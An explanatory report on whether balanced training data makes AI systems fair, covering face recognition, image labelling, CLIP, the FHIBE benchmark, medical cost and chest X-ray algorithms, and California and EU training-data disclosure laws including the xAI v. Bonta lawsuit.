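$$G = \frac{D}{D-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |e_i-e_j|}{2D^2\,\bar{e}}$$

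Here *D* is the number of groups, *e* is a group's error rate and *ē* is the average of those rates. The result is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors.

Researchers trained a standard model, ArcFace, on a balanced set of 1.3 million photos and again on a larger, unbalanced set. On one test, inequality in false matches was 0.64 with either set. On another, it was 0.44 with balanced data and 0.82 with unbalanced data. But false non-matches were less equal with balanced data on both tests. Their inequality was 0.13 with balanced data and 0.06 with unbalanced data on the first test, and 0.20 and 0.13 on the second. Because the unbalanced set was larger, this comparison can't isolate the effect of balance, though developers often face the same choice between a balanced dataset and a bigger one.

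Fairness depended on the model as well as the data. When Linghu and colleagues trained a larger network on the same balanced photos, inequality in false matches rose from 0.64 to 0.88 on the first test. But fairness improved on an older measure, which gives each group its own ideal threshold. A company could therefore report progress on the older measure while its product became less fair at a border gate.

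They also changed the training method, without adding any photos, to separate the most similar-looking people within each ethnic group more clearly. With the smaller network and balanced data, this modestly reduced inequality in false matches, from 0.64 to 0.58 on the first test and from 0.44 to 0.42 on the second.

*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) offers more support for balanced data. It compared gender classifiers trained on three datasets. Training on the dataset built to fill demographic gaps cut the largest racial gap in true positive rates by more than half, with a modest loss of overall accuracy.

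*SynthFaces* (2026) tested a balanced set of computer-generated faces. Across five tests, the average ratio between racial groups' rates of missed matches was 1.10, where 1 means equality, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on another dataset, Vec2Face. Overall accuracy was again lower. In both experiments the datasets differed in more than their balance, so balance may not fully explain the more equal error rates.

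### Balancing other images of people

Balance between groups can also mean that men and women appear equally often with each label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this kind of balance using everyday photos from COCO, which has labels for objects, and imSitu, which has labels for activities such as cooking. They trained models to predict these labels but not gender.

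Wang and colleagues then trained a second model to guess a person's gender from the labels alone. If it does better than a coin toss, the labels carry information about gender, which the researchers call leakage. They also measured leakage from the first model's predictions. To make the comparison fair, they added random errors to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the predictions. Bias amplification is the difference:

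$$\Delta = \lambda_{model} - \lambda_{labels}$$

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender guessed correctly from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed correctly from predictions | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing nearly removed the information about gender from the labels, but the models' predictions still revealed it, and amplification rose slightly.

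Balancing helped, but "not enough" is a fair summary. Leakage from the COCO model's predictions fell by seven points, but balancing meant discarding almost three-quarters of the COCO images, which made the model less accurate. The measure may also exaggerate amplification, because the second model received the first model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no labels, and scores can carry more information than labels.

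Wang and colleagues had more success with a different remedy, training the model to do its task while making gender hard to guess from its internal representation of the image. On the original data, amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points for COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 for imSitu, with little loss of accuracy. Combining this method with balanced data reduced amplification further, to 2.5 points for COCO and 4.6 for imSitu.

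In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing on a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, each on a billion image-text pairs. They measured whether a model favoured "man" or "woman" for images with no clue to gender, and whether it associated occupations with one gender. Balancing the data reduced both biases.

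The timing of the balanced data mattered for only one bias, the model's default gender. Using the data for just the last 10% of training had a large effect on that bias. Associations with occupations faded only gradually, in line with the total time spent on balanced data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore be able to correct the default gender with a short period of training on balanced data, but not the stereotypes about jobs.

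Balancing the training data made CLIP better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. Better data filtering and a newer model design seemed to remove this drawback. Even so, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that balancing is "insufficient" to make the model behave fairly in use.

### Why equal numbers can leave a gap

One reason is the quality of the photos a system receives in use, which adding more people to its training set doesn't improve. NIST attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall or short.

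The quality of training photos may also differ between groups. Gwilliam and colleagues trained separate models on 7,000 people from each racial category. The model trained only on Caucasian faces scored 76.4% on Asian faces, higher than the 71.8% scored by the model trained only on Asian faces. Asian faces filled more of the frame in the training photos than in the test photos, which may partly explain the gap. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) similarly argues that examples from the same group do not contribute equally to a model's performance on that group, so balancing the number of examples across ethnic labels may not give the fairest result.

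It also matters whether a dataset is balanced by number of people or by number of photos. Gwilliam and colleagues found that extra photos of people already in the dataset almost always improved accuracy more than the same number of photos of new people.

Another reason is that some unlabelled features correlate with group membership. Wang and colleagues give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking. If children often appear in the cooking pictures, the model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking more often for women. A developer could also balance how often children appear with men and women, but there will always be other unlabelled features.

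The task can also be harder for some groups. When Gwilliam and colleagues tested each single-race model on its own group, the scores were 89.1% for Caucasian faces, 85.5% for African, 75.8% for Indian and 71.8% for Asian, a gap of 17 points even though each model was trained on the same number of people. The test set deliberately uses the most similar-looking pairs of different people within each group, and those pairs may be harder in some groups than in others. The gap therefore does not show that some groups' faces are inherently harder to tell apart.

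### Where balance helps most

None of this justifies leaving a group out of the training data. In Gwilliam and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on Caucasian faces scored 66.5% on African faces. Making a quarter of the training set African raised that to 74.8% and lowered the score on Caucasian faces by only half a percentage point. Making the set entirely African added only four more points to the score on African faces.

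*D3G* (2025) draws a similar lesson from FairFace, a dataset that Karkkainen and Joo built in 2021 to balance race, sex and age. Models trained on FairFace performed better on new datasets that had more non-white faces than usual.

The first examples from a missing group therefore seem to help the most. A standard that sets a minimum for each group would capture much of this benefit and be easier to defend than one that requires equal shares.

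### FHIBE, a test set built on consent

Most image datasets used in fairness research came from the web, as did the much larger LAION-5B, and few of the people in them agreed to take part. Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to show that images can be collected with consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They reported their own pronouns, ancestry, age and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a face.

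FHIBE is a test set. Its terms forbid using it to train AI, except for methods that detect or reduce bias (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). A company can use FHIBE to find a gap in error rates between groups, but generally needs other data to close it. A model trained entirely on scraped photos can also be tested on FHIBE, so good results would not show whether the people in the training data had consented.

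Participants signed a consent form written to comply with the GDPR. Recruiters told them that their photos would be public and that someone might misuse them, for instance to make deepfakes. Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photos was 12 times that.

Anyone in the photos can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their payment. Sony commits to processing requests within 30 days, publishing a new version of the dataset without the images and telling every user to delete the old one. It also tries to replace the withdrawn images. Withdrawal cannot undo research or software that others have already derived from the data.

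Sony spent about $308,500 collecting 28,703 photos, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to roughly $74 per published photo, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. At $10.75 each, the 1.3 million photos in Linghu and colleagues' balanced training set would cost about $14 million to collect, and a billion images for CLIP would cost almost $11 billion. Larger projects might lower the cost per photo, but Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that ethical collection at the scale of AI training remains an unsolved problem.

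Sony rejected 5,855 photos because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It later removed another 3,848, partly because some contributors might have submitted other people's pictures. The suspicious photos were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania, so removing them made the dataset less balanced. Suppliers had offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. This may have encouraged fraud, in which case the efforts to pay fairly and recruit diverse people made consent harder to verify.

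FHIBE has too few older people, and 44.7% of its photos come from Africa. It is also small for finding performance gaps between narrow groups. Dividing it by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine photos each, whereas the lender in the earlier example needed 865 people to measure one group's error rate precisely. Many models do better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets because people in its photos are usually close to the camera and near the centre of the frame, so a good score may overstate how well a model will work elsewhere.

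The detailed labels are its main advantage, because they help researchers look for the cause of a gap:

- Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in hairstyles.
- Models that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair.
- One face detector did worse on people who use "he/him" pronouns, in part because bald heads were harder to detect.
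- When asked what crime a person had committed, BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

These explanations rest on statistical associations, so a developer would still need to test whether fixing the suspected cause closes the gap. But they can help a developer find a better remedy than collecting more photos of the affected group. For example, a developer could train the verification models to handle changes of hairstyle, using photos of people from any group.

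FHIBE's licence also forbids using the dataset to evaluate law enforcement tools, emotion recognition and certain high-risk systems in areas such as education, work and immigration. The ban may reassure people who don't want their faces to help improve police software. It also means that a company selling face recognition to the police cannot use FHIBE to check for the kind of error that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest.

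## Medical AI: when representative data still gives unfair results

Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so the labels in a face recognition dataset can be close to perfect. Medical labels are often less certain. A developer who wants to predict how much care patients need must choose something measurable to stand in for need, such as their medical bills. If this measure reflects need less accurately for some groups than for others, the dataset has label bias, and adding more people to it usually doesn't help.

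### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on rare access to its inputs, predictions and label. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. Selected patients get more attention from nurses and extra appointments, but places are limited because this care is expensive.

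The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the total cost of their care in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

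The algorithm was nearly unbiased as a predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who checked the predictions only against the cost label would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency care and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

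To measure the disparity, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to match that figure, because the simulation used the patients' actual health in the year the algorithm had to predict.

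### Why more data does not fix the label

Suppose that two groups of patients, A and B, are equally ill. The health system spends $1,000 a year per unit of need on group A but only $700 on group B. A model predicts these costs perfectly, and patients qualify for extra care at a predicted cost of $8,000. The need at which a patient qualifies is

$$n_A = \frac{8000}{1000} = 8 \qquad n_B = \frac{8000}{700} \approx 11.4$$

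A patient in group A with 8 units of need gets a place, but a patient in group B with 11 units does not. If each group has 100 patients at every whole number of units from 1 to 12, 500 patients qualify from group A and 100 from group B.

The data in this example is already balanced and matches the population exactly, so collecting more of it only makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently. Patients in group B with 10 units of need have average costs of $7,000. If those costs have a standard deviation of $5,000, an average based on 100 such patients has a standard error of $500, so about 2% of the time it will exceed $8,000 by chance and these patients will qualify. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is $50, and these patients have practically no chance of qualifying.

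Changing the proportions of the two groups doesn't help either, as long as the inputs reveal a patient's group, because the model learns each group's costs separately. If the inputs gave no clue to the group, a model trained on equal numbers of patients from each would predict $850 per unit for everyone, and both groups would qualify at about 9.4 units. Leaving out race isn't enough to achieve this, as the real algorithm shows, because a patient's past bills already reflect the lower spending.

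Changing the label does work. If the model predicted need itself, the same 600 places would go to the 300 sickest people in each group.

### What happened when researchers changed the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's own patients. The models differed only in their labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table describes the top 3% of patients by each model's predictions.

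| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The new cost model was trained on the population it would serve, while the commercial algorithm was trained on a national dataset. By most definitions the new model's data was more representative, yet it selected the smallest share of Black patients. Switching the label from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled that share but made predictions of total costs less accurate, which matters if the programme's main aim is to save money.

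The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, although the study does not show whether patients became healthier as a result.

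Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

A small balanced dataset can still help a developer spot a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined the same three labels using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Its method, AEquity, identified the least biased of the three from this sample.

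### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Models that read chest X-rays also make more mistakes about some groups, though the cause is less clear. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on each of three large US datasets and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom a model marks as "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide whom to see first, these patients would wait longer.

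On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients with more than one of these traits. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than White women.

A shortage of data might explain some of these gaps, since only 2.2% of the Boston images came from people under 20. But 47.8% came from women, so a shortage can't easily explain their higher rate of underdiagnosis. Women and people under 20 were still the most underdiagnosed when the three datasets were combined.

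The underdiagnosed groups generally had fewer false alarms, so the models leaned towards calling these patients healthy rather than simply being less accurate for them. One possible reason is the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Nobody had checked whether the software was equally accurate for all groups, and the reports may repeat doctors' tendency to underdiagnose some patients. If so, the true gap could be larger than the measured one, because a model that repeats a doctor's missed diagnosis is scored as correct.

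As in the earlier hiring example, the fairness measures conflict because the groups differ in how common the outcome is. A "no finding" result was more reliable for women and younger people than for men and older people. Separate thresholds for each group could equalise underdiagnosis but might create large gaps in false alarms, and the hospital would need to know each patient's group.

The pattern differed in the dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the models underdiagnosed men more than women and people over 80 more than other age groups. The NIH hospital admits patients because it is studying their illnesses, so they differ from ordinary patients. The result for people over 80 also rests on a very small sample.

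Newer and more capable models still show these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested models that learn from images and text together. On the Boston data, underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 cases, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

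*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives good reason not to dismiss representativeness. It found that models performed best on the age and sex groups with the most scans and substantially worse on patients under 40 or over 65. This is a correlation, and age also changes how disease looks on an X-ray, so the number of scans may not fully explain the gap.

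*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested the effect of biased labels. Researchers relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels, using several datasets and ways of grouping patients. When a model could not easily identify a patient's group from the images, the false labels did no statistically significant harm, because the model learned what the disease looks like from the other group's correct labels. When it could identify the group, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. This matches the cost example, in which the gap disappears if nothing in the data reveals a patient's group.

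For rare diseases, even measuring a gap between groups is difficult. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail* (2026) recommends that developers report the number of cases behind each result, the result's uncertainty, and how many ill patients the model misses in each group. They should also report the threshold for acting on a score and the extra work a lower threshold would create. A model can rank patients well and still miss many ill people in one group if its threshold is too high.

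### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

A fairness gap that a developer closes at one hospital may reappear at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston dataset to identify four kinds of result, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They tested the models on that dataset and on data from five other sources in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by age, race, sex, and sex and race together.

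On the Boston data, several methods reduced the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. Giving small groups more weight in training, a form of balancing, helped in some cases. Methods that hid demographic information from the model or focused on the worst-served group could close a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in missed cases of enlarged heart. But fairer models sometimes did worse on other useful measures, including how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes.

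Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but this was not true of fairness. The researchers examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. Fairness in Boston was therefore a useful guide to fairness elsewhere in only about half the combinations.

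One model shows how this can happen. Yang and colleagues trained it on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, where its underdiagnosis rates for women and men were practically equal. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The change in a gap between two hospitals is just the difference between the two groups' changes:

$$\text{gap}_{new} - \text{gap}_{old} = \Delta_{women} - \Delta_{men}$$

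(The published figures differ slightly from this sum because of rounding.) Even with carefully balanced Stanford data, the developer could not have detected the problem, because it came from how the move affected each group.

Hospitals differ in their scanners and procedures as well as their patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports that a standard model could identify the source dataset of an X-ray almost perfectly. A model may therefore rely on features specific to a hospital instead of signs of disease.

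Training on data from several hospitals may help. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that it made models more reliable at new sites. The review also found that some models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people a model correctly clears) at outside hospitals. These findings concern overall performance, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that fairness does not necessarily improve with it.

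Yang and colleagues also asked which model a developer should choose without any data from the new hospital. On average, choosing the model whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. This approach won't suit every case, since sex and age can be causes of disease that a model may need to take into account.

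Many studies still use data from only one setting. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, from 2026, narrowed gaps between groups when distinguishing two types of heart failure, partly by adding altered copies of the training images. But all the patients were in hospital with fluid on their lungs, and the paper recommends tests at other hospitals.

A model can also perform unevenly across groups that are not demographic, such as patients with different diseases. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, from 2025, tested a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. The model worked about equally well for men and women, so a check by sex alone would have missed its uneven performance across diseases. It was much better at ranking the risks of patients with circulatory diseases than of those with cancer (0.86 versus 0.77, where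 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together is a voluntary standard for health datasets, developed with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 29 recommendations.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for the people who create datasets. They should describe where the data came from, what patients were told about its use, which groups are present or missing, and how they recorded traits such as ethnicity. They should disclose likely measurement errors, such as the tendency of pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger, to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. They should also explain who chose the labels and flag any at high risk of bias.

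The other eleven are for people who use the data to build or test medical AI. Before testing, they should identify the groups the system might harm or serve badly. They should then report its performance for each group, including the uncertainty, and look for unexpected gaps. They should also explain how the data differs from the system's intended patients, and plan how to monitor and reduce any risks.

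These recommendations would probably have exposed the cost label. Alderman and colleagues give healthcare cost as an example of a stand-in for need that both dataset creators and users should report. Reporting matters here because comparing accuracy between groups would not have been enough. A biased algorithm passes that test if accuracy is measured against cost, so someone has to compare its predictions with patients' actual health.

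The recommended tests would also reveal many of the gaps in chest X-ray models, provided that the dataset records the relevant groups. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did their study, the Stanford and NIH datasets recorded only age and sex, so nobody could use them to compare Black and White patients. An explanation from the datasets' creators of why they left out race wouldn't make that comparison possible. Testing by group also wouldn't reveal an error that the training and test labels share.

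The standard is weakest on differences between hospitals. It calls for data that represents the intended patients and for monitoring after launch, which should lead a careful developer to test at several sites. But it does not require a test at each new hospital, and no one could have predicted the gap in Boston from documentation of the Stanford data.

STANDING Together sets no maximum gap between groups, and developers who can't follow a recommendation may explain why instead. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to encourage reflection rather than serve as a checklist. This flexibility suits a standard that covers many countries and diseases, but it leaves regulators to decide when a disclosed bias is bad enough to keep a product off the market.

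*Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (2026) compared five existing forms for documenting datasets, including datasheets, and found that none fully covered the recommended information. Even Healthsheet, a version made for health data, covered less than 60% of it.

In 2021, the medical device regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada jointly published principles for machine learning, one of which is that datasets should represent the intended patients. The cost algorithm could have satisfied that principle. The EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk medical devices to address what their data is supposed to measure, which bears more directly on the choice of label.

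The British regulator's programme for reforming the rules on medical software includes STANDING Together as a tool for identifying bias. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI on data from outside sources. They argued that regulators should consider monitoring how products perform in use, including whether they become less fair.

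## Laws that make companies publish training-data summaries and bias audits

Datasheets and the STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary, so developers can choose not to describe a dataset that would embarrass them. Two recent laws make some disclosure compulsory. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to publish summaries of their training data. The EU AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models, with fines possible since August 2026. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to screen applicants to publish figures on whom it selects, but they need not publish anything about the data behind the software.

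None of the three laws restricts what data a developer may use. Publication can change a model only indirectly, for example if critics use a summary to embarrass the developer, or if the developer drops a dataset to avoid disclosing it.

### Who must publish under AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California, even for free. The developer must post documentation on its website about the data used to train the system. This requirement covers systems released since January 2022, and developers must meet it again before each update that materially changes what a system does or how well it works.

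AGORA's text of *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines a developer as any person, company, or state or local agency that builds or substantially modifies an AI system. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and sells the result therefore seems to count as a developer, but it may not have to describe the original pretraining data, because the law refers to data "used by the developer". The law counts testing and validation as training, so developers must also describe their test sets.

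The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems whose only purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace, and defence or national-security systems available only to the federal government. A hospital's medical staff also don't count as members of the public, so a hospital could build a generative tool for its own doctors without posting anything. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law has no exemption for small companies or for models whose parameters anyone can download.

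The law covers only generative AI, so it leaves out many of the systems that make decisions about people. It would not cover the algorithm that ranked American patients by predicted cost, although one of its requirements might have exposed that algorithm's flaw. Developers must state the types of labels used in labelled data, and the algorithm's label was cost.

### What developers have posted in California

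The law requires a "high-level summary" covering at least twelve items. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* deals with them in a single summary of about 250 words for all the company's systems.

| Required item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers |
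| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points (ranges allowed) | "Trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words) |
| Types of data, or types of labels | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content, with nothing on labels |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain |
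| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Partners give access to some of it |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning or other processing, and why | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes |

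OpenAI's disclosure adds hardly anything to what was already widely known. OpenAI names no dataset, website or partner. Because the answers cover all its systems together, readers can't tell whether two models were trained on different data. The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so "2021" presumably refers only to data for the systems that the law covers.

Other developers have published more structured disclosures, though not necessarily more informative ones. Anthropic's posting is more organised than OpenAI's, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other companies to model theirs on these two. PYMNTS's January report on both, *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), found broad descriptions that stopped well short of dataset-level detail. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025)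 follows the statute's numbering and lists publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, the last including synthetic data and data the company commissioned. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

Fuller answers to the twelve items would still leave gaps, because no item covers whom the data represents or whether the developer looked for bias. The item on cleaning is the closest to a safety question, since a developer could use it to report removing dangerous material. But OpenAI's answer shows how easily a developer can satisfy it with a general statement.

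AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. A California Assembly committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, as a likely means of enforcement. According to Popular AI, the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule. It is easy to bring a case against a developer that posts nothing, but a case against one that posts 250 words would depend on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

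### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It posted its own short disclosure the next day. It then asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

xAI's first claim was that the law takes its property without compensation, by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had argued mostly in generalities, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) recounts. It had not claimed that its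 own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Any company making this claim has to describe the secret fairly precisely in order to protect it, although courts can keep such evidence confidential.

xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague, because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of items is open-ended. Bernal was unpersuaded, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. The judge left open whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from someone else.

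The free-speech claim was the strongest. Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, requiring a company to publish something regulates its speech, and the outcome often depends on which test a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains these tests. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary. A more lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, allows compelled statements that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

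Judge Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. The judge applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test, which the Supreme Court has used only for misleading advertising. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but that there was "a distinct possibility" it would once both sides had produced more evidence on whether the law demands too much.

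xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The company wants strict scrutiny, and says that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals about what data to collect. California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so xAI could lose it and still win the case.

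California's lawyers defend AB 2013 against xAI by arguing that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. If the state wins on that basis, it will probably struggle to demand the names of individual datasets later.

A broad ruling for xAI would affect more than training-data laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws at risk. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, thinks the courts will probably side with the state.

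Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about a product rather than judgements. On that view, a law that made developers publish their data sources would be safer than one that made them assess their data for bias. But a list of sources is less useful for reducing bias than an assessment of the data.

### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This requirement already applies and is separate from Article 10, which covers representative data for high-risk systems. Its main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright.

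Unlike California, the EU supplies a template, which the European Commission's AI Office wrote in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". The template covers every stage of training. The provider ticks one of three size ranges for each kind of content and names its web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and the large public datasets it used. It also describes its use of licensed data, users' conversations and synthetic data, and explains how it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content.

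A provider must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. If a large company took material from two million domains, its list should have 200,000 entries. An illustrator whose small personal site fell in the other 90% would not find it on the list.

Private datasets get more protection from disclosure. If a provider did not license such a dataset from rightsholders and its use is not already public, the provider need only describe it "in a general manner". The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the AI Office regards this as a balance between transparency and protecting trade secrets.

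The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers, order them to comply and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

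### Who has filed a summary, and what it contains

The large developers mostly waited until the AI Office could punish them. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions of their training data, with far less detail than the template requires. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. The company finished the summary for GPT-6 Astra one day before that model's launch.

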